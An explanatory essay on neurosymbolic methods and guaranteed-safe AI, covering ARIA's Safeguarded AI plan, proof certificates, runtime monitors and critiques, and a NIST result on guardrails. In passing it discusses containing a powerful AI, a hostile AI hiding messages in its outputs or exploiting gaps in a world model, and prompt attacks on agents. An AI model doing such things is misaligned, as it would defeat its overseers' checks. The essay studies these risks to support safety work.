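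Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) try to fix this in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*. They work at UCLA, which has an ANSR team, though ANSR may not have paid for this paper. In their method, the language model first writes a complete draft. The software then builds a simpler probability model of texts close to the draft, in which each word's probability depends only on the draft's other words. This model is easy to combine with a logical rule, so the software can draw several alternatives that all obey the rule. It then chooses among them using weights that correct for the difference between the two models. Every output satisfies the rule, and the mix of outputs is close to what the original model would produce if texts that break the rule were discarded.

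The method solved every Sudoku puzzle it was tested on, while GPT-4o solved about 45% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 26%. Both of those models are long out of date. The method's perfect score also comes more from the rule than from the network, because a proper Sudoku has only one legal solution, so any method that guarantees a legal grid must get it right. Ordinary Sudoku software also solves these puzzles every time.

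The team also kept a language model from using any expression on a list of toxic ones, and its outputs were less toxic than those from similar methods. The method guarantees only that the listed expressions won't appear, so an output can still be toxic.

### Learning through logic

Logic can also help to train a network. Suppose a team has pairs of handwritten digits and knows the sum of each pair, but nobody has labelled the individual digits. For one pair, a network reads the first digit as a 3 with probability 0.9 or an 8 with probability 0.1. It reads the second as a 4 with probability 0.8 or a 9 with probability 0.2. Ordinary code applies the rule "add them":

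| Digits | Sum | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 and 9 | 12 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 8 and 4 | 12 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 8 and 9 | 17 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

Two combinations give 12, so its total probability is 0.26. If the correct sum is 7, a standard training penalty is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The penalty shrinks if the network assigns a higher probability to the 3 or the 4, so training adjusts the network's weights to raise those probabilities.

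If the correct sum is 12, the penalty is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. The pair 3 and 9 accounts for 0.18 of the 0.26, or 69%, and the pair 8 and 4 accounts for the other 31%. Training therefore pushes the probability that the second digit is a 9 up from 20% towards 69%, and the probability that the first digit is an 8 up from 10% towards 31%. After many such examples, the network can learn to recognise individual digits from the sums alone.

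This takes more computation as the number of digits grows, because five digits have 100,000 combinations. Scallop, a programming language for this kind of learning, saves time by keeping only the *k* most likely combinations. With *k* = 1 in the example, it would keep only 3 and 9 as an explanation for 12 and give that sum a probability of 0.18.

A network can get a sum right without reading the digits correctly. If the team knows only whether each sum is odd or even, the network could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still get every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It's a serious problem for assurance because a proof about the addition rule would still hold even though the symbols no longer meant what their names suggest.

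### Does the logic make a system easier to trust?

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning through logic improves assurance. The funding came from the internal research programme of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, not from ANSR.

The team compared ordinary networks with networks whose output feeds a Scallop program. Some tasks were to add handwritten digits or count how many were a 3 or a 4. In others, the program identified objects in photographs from concepts such as "has wheels", identified leaves from their shape, edge and texture, or recognized spoken words from their sounds. The Pathfinder task was to decide whether a path connects two dots.

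The attacker in these tests could see everything inside the system, including the logic, and made small changes to the input to cause mistakes. For most image tasks, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range. That was enough to defeat every leaf model completely, so the team used a limit of about 0.7% for leaves. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed, with *k* = 3 for all the Scallop systems.

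| Task | Accuracy, network only | Accuracy, with logic | Lost to attack, network only | Lost to attack, with logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
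| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

Logic helped a great deal with arithmetic. The ordinary network failed at adding five digits partly because some sums are rare. Of the 100,000 combinations, 6,000 add up to 22 and only one adds up to 0, so the network gets few examples of very low or very high sums. The Scallop system doesn't need examples of every sum because a programmer wrote the rules of addition into it, which makes the accuracy comparison a bit lopsided. The counting task is more informative because both systems were about equally accurate, and the one with logic still lost much less accuracy under attack.

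The digit systems with logic also lost less accuracy under blur, fog and rotation. When the team distorted the images in the five-digit counting task, the ordinary network lost 28% of its accuracy and the Scallop system lost 15%. On photographs and leaves, the two kinds of system lost similar shares.

The rules for photographs may explain some of the poor results on them. They distinguish a truck from a car only by whether it has a trailer, and a cat from a dog only by its retractable claws. Many trucks have no trailer, and a cat's claws are rarely visible in a small photograph. These rules are true or nearly true as background knowledge, but they depend on details that the picture may not show. Better rules might have improved the results, so the results are weak evidence against using logic in image recognition generally.

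On Pathfinder, the network learned a reasoning shortcut. It was supposed to mark where the dots and the path were, so that the logic could determine whether the path connected the dots. Richards and colleagues plotted the marks and found that the network was instead signaling its answer by switching a single dot on or off in the same region of every image. Before the attack, the system was about as accurate as the ordinary network, and someone who looked only at that accuracy might have chosen the more fragile system. The attack destroyed nearly all of its accuracy. People could at least see the problem, because the system had an intermediate step that they could inspect.

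Richards and colleagues also checked whether the systems' stated confidence matched how often they were right. Logic brought no general improvement, and the worst mismatches were often larger with it. For spoken words, the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers was 6.5 percentage points for the ordinary network. With logic, the gap was 11.2 points at *k* = 3 but 2.6 at *k* = 20, where overall accuracy was also slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Changing *k* after training made almost no difference on any task.

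DARPA hoped that symbolic knowledge would reduce the need for training data, and here too the benefit depended on the task. Trained on 5% of the usual data, the Scallop system added three digits correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary network. With the same share of data, the ordinary network did better than Scallop on photographs (41% to 30%) and spoken words (45% to 42%).

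## How was ARIA's original plan meant to guarantee safety?

ARIA planned to let a powerful AI design control systems for things like electricity grids without anyone having to trust that AI. People would write down how the grid works and how much risk they accept. The AI, shut inside a secure facility, would produce a controller and a proof that it would keep the risk within that limit. A simple program would check the proof. Once the controller was running, a monitor and a backup would guard against mistakes in the description of the grid.

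In ARIA's 2024 thesis, David Dalrymple ("davidad") wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition the controller might plausibly meet, even if there are infinitely many. For each one, the probability of an unsafe outcome must be at most some figure *p*. He thought tests of language models fall far short of this, because users can ask questions in ways the testers never tried or build a model into larger programs.

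Under the original plan, the powerful AI would never have left the facility. ARIA wanted it to produce "narrower AI applications", each with a guarantee for the setting where it would be used. The plan would therefore not have made a general chatbot safe to release.

### From a description of the grid to a checked controller

Suppose a grid operator wants software that decides when large batteries charge and discharge. Engineers first need a world model that covers how demand varies, when power lines overheat and how often power stations fail. AI assistants would help write it. One might question the engineers, another might extract equations from scientific papers, and a third might fit the model to measurements. Each assistant would propose changes to a shared model, as programmers do with shared code, and people would review every change.

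Dalrymple limited these assistants to roughly human ability, presumably because the reviewers have to trust the model and a much cleverer AI might put something in it that they wouldn't notice. The AI that designs the controller could be far more capable.

The model also has to include people, such as customers who all switch on their heating at once. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing the ways people might behave, without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

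Next comes the specification. Dalrymple's example compares the controller with one that does nothing:

P(someone is harmed under the controller who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

If a storm would have cut off a hospital anyway, the blackout doesn't count against the controller. It does count if the controller drained a battery that would have kept the hospital running. A controller that could have saved the hospital but didn't would still pass this safety test, so the operator also needs a specification of how well the controller must do its job, which the plan included. The limit on the probability of harm must also specify a time period. If it applied to each hour separately, the chance of at least one such harm in a year could be as high as 58%.

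Dalrymple wanted people with a stake in the system, not engineers alone, to choose the limit. They would discuss in groups which risks were acceptable and then decide whether each controller should go into use. He worried that a method for making AI provably obey any specification would work equally well for a specification that ignored the people affected.

The contained AI then trains a controller in simulation. Whenever the verification software finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, that situation becomes training material. The AI also searches for a proof certificate. ARIA wanted certificates to show that a solution was unique as well as correct, presumably so that a hostile AI couldn't hide a message or a weakness in its choice among equally good solutions.

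Finally, the proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If it rejects the certificate, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again. The checker also needs a proof of correctness, which is feasible because checkers can be very small. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size at a few hundred lines of code.

### A certificate worked in full

Suppose the engineers can describe the state of the grid with a single whole number, its risk level. The level starts at 0, and at each step it rises by one with probability 1/3 or falls by one with probability 2/3. It can fall without limit. A blackout occurs if it reaches 10. The operator wants to know the chance that this *ever* happens. Simulations can't settle this, because every simulation stops after finitely many steps.

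The certificate is a formula that gives each level *x* a score:

V(x) = 2^(x − 10)

The score is 1 at level 10, 1/2 at level 9, and 1/1,024 at level 0. It doubles when the level rises and halves when the level falls, so the average score after one more step is:

1/3 × 2V(x) + 2/3 × V(x)/2 = 2/3 V(x) + 1/3 V(x) = V(x)

The average therefore stays the same from one step to the next. If we start a huge number of runs from level 0 and stop each one at a blackout or after *n* steps, whichever comes first, the average score across all the runs is still 1/1,024. Every run that ended in a blackout has a score of 1, and no run has a score below zero. If more than 1 in 1,024 runs had ended in a blackout, those runs alone would push the average above 1/1,024. So the chance of a blackout within *n* steps is at most 1/1,024. This is true for any *n*, so the chance of ever having a blackout is at most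 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

In this example the limit is also the exact answer. Runs that avoid a blackout eventually fall to very low levels, where the score is almost zero, so the whole average must come from the runs that have one.

The certificate is easy to check. The checker confirms that the score is never negative, that it is at least 1 at level 10, and that it does not rise on average from any level below 10. It then compares the starting score with the accepted risk.

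Finding the formula is harder, because there are infinitely many candidates and most of them fail. For example, 3^(x − 10) would give a much lower bound on the risk, but its average grows by a factor of 11/9 at each step, so the checker would reject it. The formula 1.5^(x − 10) passes because its average shrinks slightly, but it only proves that the risk is at most 1.7%. A wrong guess by the AI therefore wastes some computing time, and a mediocre guess gives a weaker guarantee that is still true.

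Even the best certificate here only proves a risk of at most 1 in 1,024, about ten times Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000, so the AI would have to train a better controller. If the new controller cut the chance of an upward step to 1/4, 3^(x − 10) would be a valid certificate, since 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1. It would prove a risk of at most 1 in 59,049, and the checker would accept it.

The same method works when nobody knows the exact probabilities. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of an upward step, *u*, is never more than 1/3 and may change from one step to the next. Each step multiplies the average of the original score by 2*u* + (1 − *u*)/2, which is 0.5 + 1.5*u*. That is never more than 1, so the limit of 0.1% still holds.

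A supermartingale is a score whose average never rises. ARIA listed a related type, the reach-avoid supermartingale, among the certificates it wanted to support. A reach-avoid supermartingale can show that a system will probably reach its goal without entering an unsafe state.

A real grid has thousands of continuously varying quantities, and its certificate might be a neural network. The checker would then have to confirm that the condition on the average holds for infinitely many states, which takes far more than one line of algebra. Dalrymple hoped to divide those states into a finite number of regions and certify each one. Checking would probably still take less computation than searching, but the difference could be much smaller than in the example.

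### If the model is wrong

The promised limit of 0.1% depends on the chance of an upward step being 1/3. If the real chance is 40%, the risk of a blackout is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, which is about 18 times the promised limit. If it is 50%, a blackout is eventually certain. Critics doubt that anyone can model complicated systems well enough, and Dalrymple did not assume that the models would be perfect.

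He wanted a monitor to compare incoming data with the assumptions behind the proof. In the example, the monitor would count upward steps. If the model were right, about 33 of the first 100 steps would be upward, and a count of 40 wouldn't be unusual. After 1,000 steps the count should be about 333, and a count of 400 would be strong evidence that the model was wrong. So a monitor can catch a modest error, but the blackout may happen before it has enough data.

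The monitor also needs a backup controller to switch to. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can safely turn off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. ARIA wanted a backup that does the job less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

One design that Dalrymple cited, the "black-box simplex architecture", uses the backup even when the monitor has detected no problem. Before each action, software checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. For example, a drone flies towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its backup is to brake, which takes 10 metres. The software checks every half-second. When the drone is 17 metres from the wall, another half-second of flight would leave it 12 metres away, with enough room to brake, so the software allows it. At the next check, another half-second would leave only 7 metres, so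 the software blocks it and the backup brakes, stopping the drone 2 metres from the wall.

The backup also takes over if the check runs out of time. This is safe because the previous check proved that the backup can stop the drone from where it is now. The main controller can therefore be an unverified neural network, but the model of the drone's braking still has to be right.

Another precaution is to approve a controller for a limited period. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an *ε* of one in a million per minute, this lower bound is about 99% for a week but only 59% for a year. Shorter periods also make the proofs easier to find. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate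 of *ε*, which someone has to supply.

### How strong the guarantee would be

The plan belongs to the family of guaranteed-safe approaches that Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues defined in May 2024. Under their definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

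The last requirement is very demanding. For a grid controller, it might include the effect of a price change on a family that can't afford heating, if the specification counts that as harm.

The definition allows weaker and stronger versions of each component, and the group ranked these versions by how much safety each would give if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column doesn't correspond to level 4 in another.

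| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | Human judges' opinions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with human-made ones | Plain language that an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
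| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
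| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | An estimate that would become exact with unlimited computing |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in every situation | Level 6 plus a targeted search for failures |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 plus a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

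One system can mix levels. For example, engineers might prove properties of a sensor from physics but use a much rougher model of the people around it. The worked certificate's verifier is at level 9, and arguably at level 10, since a person can follow the proof.

The first version of ARIA's thesis focused mainly on proven limits (level 9). In a later revision, ARIA said it was unsure whether AI could find such proofs and widened its aim for safety checks to levels 7 to 9. It aimed for levels 2 to 4 for the world model itself and level 6 for general reasoning about that model. ARIA named no level for specifications, but a specification that AI helps write and people review would be closest to level 5.

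Including level 7 weakened the plan considerably. At that level, the software might estimate a grid's risk at 0.01% when the true figure is 1%. The estimate would become correct if the software ran forever, but the operator has to decide at some point without knowing how far off it still is. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of this kind in their definition, but also write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

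### What ARIA set out to fund

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, and designed each one to answer a common objection. It has since renumbered them.

| Area | Objection | Planned answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding (TA1) | Nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the real world | Software in which experts who aren't mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a proof checker |
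| Machine learning (TA2) | An AI that provably meets a specification would perform too badly to compete | A controller, tested in simulation, that beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
| Applications (TA3) | Businesses would use ordinary AI anyway | A working system in an organisation that needs it |

Scaffolding included the theory, the software, the user interface and, after the revision, the work on public deliberation. For the theory, Dalrymple wanted one framework that could combine the many mathematical languages engineers already use for different systems, such as differential equations for temperatures and networks of probabilities for equipment failures. A model of an epidemic could then feed into a model of the power grid when a lockdown changes the demand for power.

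ARIA planned to make the scaffolding open source but keep the machine learning secret, because software that can design a controller for any specification could also design one for a harmful specification. It therefore wanted to give the £18m grant to a single British non-profit with strong security. It ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts, although they could set up a separate non-profit. The winner also had to bring at least £3.6m from other funders.

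For applications, ARIA offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects, and planned to spend a little over £8m more on the best two to four. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using one of these systems in practice by 2028. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understand but that are too complex for current methods, such as power grids, railway signals and clinical trials. It wanted to avoid systems in which a tiny difference at the start can greatly change the outcome. These choices are sensible for a first demonstration, but they mean that a success would have provided little evidence about whether the approach works on messier problems.

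The call set aside software verification, which ARIA later came to favour, because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

The areas depended on one another, and the timetable was tight. The scaffolding teams were due to finish their software in August or September 2027, and the applications teams had to deliver products or real pilots by the end of that year. The applications teams could have used prototypes earlier, but would have had only three or four months with the finished software.

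### How gatekeepers were supposed to change the AI race

Dalrymple hoped that a working demonstration on one grid would first show that guarantees are financially worthwhile, in an area where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Scientists might then agree that powerful AI can be useful even if it works only through gatekeepers, and governments and companies might agree to use it only in that way. In the meantime, the contained AI would help build defences against "rogue AIs". Once those defences were good enough, which Dalrymple hoped would take less than 15 years, people could safely use superhuman AI more freely.

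The obvious problem is that anyone who accepts these limits may lose to a rival who doesn't. ARIA's thesis includes a simple game to show when an agreement could still hold. Two players each choose between gatekeepers and an unrestricted race. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with an unrestricted AI that turns out well, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. Dalrymple assumed that unrestricted AI has a 50% chance of causing such an accident and that gatekeepers reduce this to 0.6%. A player who uses gatekeepers against a racer wins only 5% of the time, and losing to an unrestricted AI that turns out well is worth just 0.1. He also assumed that the restrictions last ten years and that restricted AI earns about 17% of the profits of unrestricted AI during that time. The payoffs to one player are then:

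| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player uses gatekeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching its rival. If the rival uses gatekeepers, doing the same gives a payoff of 0.66 rather than 0.51, but if the rival races, it is better to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but with these numbers, a player should choose gatekeepers only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do so too.

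Certificates could help provide that confidence, because a country could check a rival's certificate without trusting the rival, much as inspections help sustain nuclear treaties. This was one reason for making the scaffolding open source. The country would also need evidence that the rival was running the certified system and not hiding another, which a certificate alone can't provide.

Dalrymple thought most people underestimated the safer path. In ARIA's account, they expected it to take 30 years and to earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI in the meantime. In the game, those figures lower the payoff for mutual restraint to about 0.23, which is less than the 0.28 each player gets if both race. Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6%. Mutual restraint would then be worth about 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 for racing against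 a player who uses gatekeepers.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident assumption between two outcomes rather than estimating it from evidence. With the payoffs in the table, if the players believed the chance was below about 34%, each would do better by racing even if the other used gatekeepers. A demonstration on a power grid could persuade them that gatekeepers are practical, but it wouldn't show them how dangerous unrestricted AI is.

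## What can a proof about a model say about the real world?

A proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model describes the world correctly. The proof can be very useful for something engineers understand well, such as a power grid. It is much less useful when the outcome depends on what one person will do or how an unfamiliar virus behaves.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the boldest claim for guarantees, that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. They reason that no AI, however clever, can do what is provably impossible. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the design software,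 the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each run only with a proof of safety.

Nora Ammann, who later took over Safeguarded AI, defends a more modest position in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She thinks the approach deserves serious investment, but she doesn't promise complete safety or a solution to every risk from AI. The usual objections apply much more strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim than to hers.

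### When the model is wrong

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, points to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even about what would happen if a transistor in the computer failed.

The grid example puts numbers on this. Its certificate limits the chance of ever reaching a blackout at level 10 to about 0.1%, but only if the chance of an upward step really is 1/3. If it is *u* instead, and *u* is below one half, the exact chance of a blackout is:

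(*u* / (1 − *u*))^10

For *u* = 0.4 this gives the familiar 1.7%, roughly 18 times the certified limit, because the proof, though correct, applies to a different grid.

Ammann replies that a model can be cautious without being exact. If it only puts a temperature below 50 degrees, and that is true, engineers can build on it without knowing the temperature. In the same way, they can certify the grid for every *u* up to 0.4. The formula 1.5^(x − 10) works as a certificate because 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1, and a smaller *u* only lowers the average. It proves a risk of at most 1.7%, which is a much weaker bound but holds for the real grid.

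Somebody still has to choose the upper limit for *u*. Suppose the engineers watch the grid for a while, find that about a third of the steps are upward, and use the top of the usual 95% range:

| Steps observed | Upper limit for *u* | Certified risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 42.6% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.3% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 34.3% | 0.15% |

The last column understates the risk. The top of a 95% range is too low about 2.5% of the time, which is far more than a certified risk of 0.15%. With 10,000 steps, the engineers could pick a limit that is too low only about 0.01% of the time. The certified risk would then be 0.21%, and that number would mean roughly what it appears to mean.

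No range for *u* helps if the model leaves something out. Suppose one step in 100 is a storm that cuts off several power stations and raises the level by five, while ordinary rises become slightly rarer, so that a third of all steps are still upward. The chance of a blackout is then between 0.4% and 2%, but just counting upward steps would not reveal the problem. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken real, formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

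A runtime monitor makes the guarantee less dependent on the model. Suppose it watches the risk level and hands over permanently to a backup controller at level 5. Under the backup, the chance of an upward step is at most 1/5, so the chance of going from level 5 to level 10 is at most (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. This limit holds even if the engineers were completely wrong about the main controller. If *u* is 0.4, the main controller reaches level 5 only 13% of the time, so the total risk falls to about 0.013%. These figures still depend on the model of the backup being right and the level moving one step at a time. If a storm takes the level from 4 to 9, the chance of a blackout under the backup is 25%.

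Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool and turned down co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, responded to Ammann's reply by saying that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That's a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but in the grid example the monitor lets the proof rely on a simple backup instead of a complicated controller, which seems well worth having.

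Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a formal model at least means writing them down. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge theory is also a model, and people rely on it every time they drive across a bridge. Unlike a bridge, however, a hostile AI might look for mistakes in the model.

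Ammann limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles. Tegmark and Omohundro set no such limit, and I think their argument fails there because a superintelligence, though unable to break a theorem, might find a physical effect that the theorem's model leaves out. For less capable AI, possible errors in the model narrow what a guarantee means but don't make it worthless.

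A bet may provide some evidence about whether proofs can apply to physical objects. After *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) set out possible projects, Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock, proved that it can't be picked, and made at least three of them. Goldhaber wins if such a lock exists and experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027. A lock is a good test because it is small and self-contained, yet people will attack it in ways its designer didn't expect.

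### When nobody can define harm

Even with a perfect model, engineers would still have to specify what the AI must not do. They often replace a vague idea like "harm" with something they can measure. Suppose the grid's specification forbids blackouts longer than a minute. A controller could meet it by cutting customers off for 59 seconds at a time. A weak optimiser might never find this trick, but a powerful AI searching for the cheapest acceptable controller might well do so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

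Chatbots are harder still, because whether a piece of advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else is going on in their life. One could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this would require a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs.

Ammann's answer is to have people specify, for each application, which states the system must stay out of, such as an overheated power line, rather than define harm in general. AI tools would look for surprising cases that the specification permits. This seems right for grids and drones, though the objection still means more work and some risk of a loophole in the specification. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

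That concession defeats the broad claim. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to be able to require that an AGI never lies, but nobody can prove that without a formal definition of lying. They acknowledge that complex requirements are hard to formalise and suggest starting with easier ones, such as requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

### People and viruses

Large groups of people can be easier to model than individuals. If a million households each have a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, and they decide independently, about 100,000 kettles will be on. The standard deviation is only 300, so the total will nearly always be within 1% of that figure. But households don't decide independently at half-time in a cup final. A cautious model could allow for all million kettles being on at once. Its guarantee would be sound, but probably too expensive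 to use, because the operator would need ten times the usual capacity for kettles.

Averages don't help if the outcome depends on one person, such as a minister who takes advice from an AI. Ammann says the approach suits such problems less well. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. I don't find this very convincing, because people might be unable to read the AI's model, and a guarantee has to cover every plan while an attacker needs only one plan to work once.

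Biology raises similar doubts. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that requiring proof that a DNA synthesiser's products are safe for humans amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine wouldn't need any biological knowledge built in. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is far more practical, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, which is the hard question, without a proof.

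Ammann suggests a way to answer part of that question. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check every protein it codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let it in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and she says it's beyond current abilities. It covers only human infection, so a disease that wiped out wheat could pass.

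### When the network is too big to verify

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for today's verification tools. One difficulty is that simple tools track only the range of possible values for each quantity. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is 0, but a tool that doesn't record that both *x*'s are the same number gives a range of −1 to 1. If such errors only doubled the width of the range at each layer of a network, 50 layers would widen it by a factor of about 10^15, making it useless. Better tools keep track of how quantities are related, but they need more computation.

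Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, and expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. They want networks to discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that AI could produce verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But such tasks need a specification, and nobody has one for recognising smoke in a photograph. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary code on the tasks where machine learning is strongest.

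A gatekeeper avoids much of this problem because it checks the AI's output rather than the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. The size of modern networks therefore rules out verifying a leading AI model directly, but it is only a small obstacle to ARIA's original plan.

### What this means for ANSR's drones

An ANSR drone can't avoid the problem so easily, because it needs a network to see. The network turns pixels into symbols that the planner uses, such as "cable, four metres ahead". Engineers might prove that the planner always keeps the drone at least two metres from every obstacle the network reports, but that proof doesn't cover a cable the network missed.

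Nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a cable. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, and "the drone stays two metres from every cable" is precise enough to state formally. But proving it requires an assumption about how often the network misses cables.

Suppose a drone's vision system misses a cable in 10% of camera frames, and the drone has ten frames to notice it. If the misses were independent, the drone would miss the cable in all ten frames once in 10 billion approaches. But a thin cable against a grey sky looks much the same in every frame. If 1% of cables are practically invisible, the drone will miss at least one cable in 100, which is 100 million times as often.

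A second sensor, such as a laser rangefinder, helps if it fails for different reasons. If the camera and the laser each miss 1% of cables independently, they both miss only one in 10,000. But fog might blind both, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together. The guarantee for a complete drone therefore depends on test results and can't be more reliable than those tests. Vanderbilt's proofs about a drone on a grid avoided this problem because the network received exact coordinates.

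The symbols do let engineers see after a crash whether the cable was missing from the list or the planner ignored it, so they know which part to repair.

### When rivals skip the proof

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that AI restricted to answering questions or writing verified tools would also be unstable, because anyone could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code that ask it for a robot's best next action, send the answer to the robot, and repeat.

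Dalrymple and colleagues reply that guarantees could become cheap, because a company could reuse a specification and a world model, whereas it has to repeat its safety tests for every new AI. This might persuade a grid operator, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants an unrestricted agent. For that reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. Omohundro has since said that enforcement would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, and he worries that models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm.

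A safety guarantee for one power grid is equally sound whether or not a rival uses such guarantees. But proofs can't make the world safe from AI unless governments also enforce their use nearly everywhere, which a proof can't ensure.

### Did NIST prove that AI can't be secured?

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system from every adversarial prompt (an input designed to make the system break its rules). The proof has little bearing on guaranteed safety, though it sounds like bad news for it.

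NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. He considers an AI system with a policy about which prompts to block, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. In the main version, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. He proves that some true statement about the blocked prompts has no proof that the checker would accept.

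He uses the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits". It must be true of some blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer. Suppose *n* is a million and the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs, find a confirmed case and print that prompt. It would need only about 20 bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. This contradicts the statement, so the checker can never confirm it.

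Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or will be blocked. A chatbot that answers ten approved questions and blocks everything else doesn't need to prove anything about program lengths. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length. In one of its two cases the statement is false, yet he counts the checker's failure to confirm it as support for a theorem about true statements.

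NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. NIST tells developers to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Good evidence from experience supports this advice, including research Vassilev cites in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

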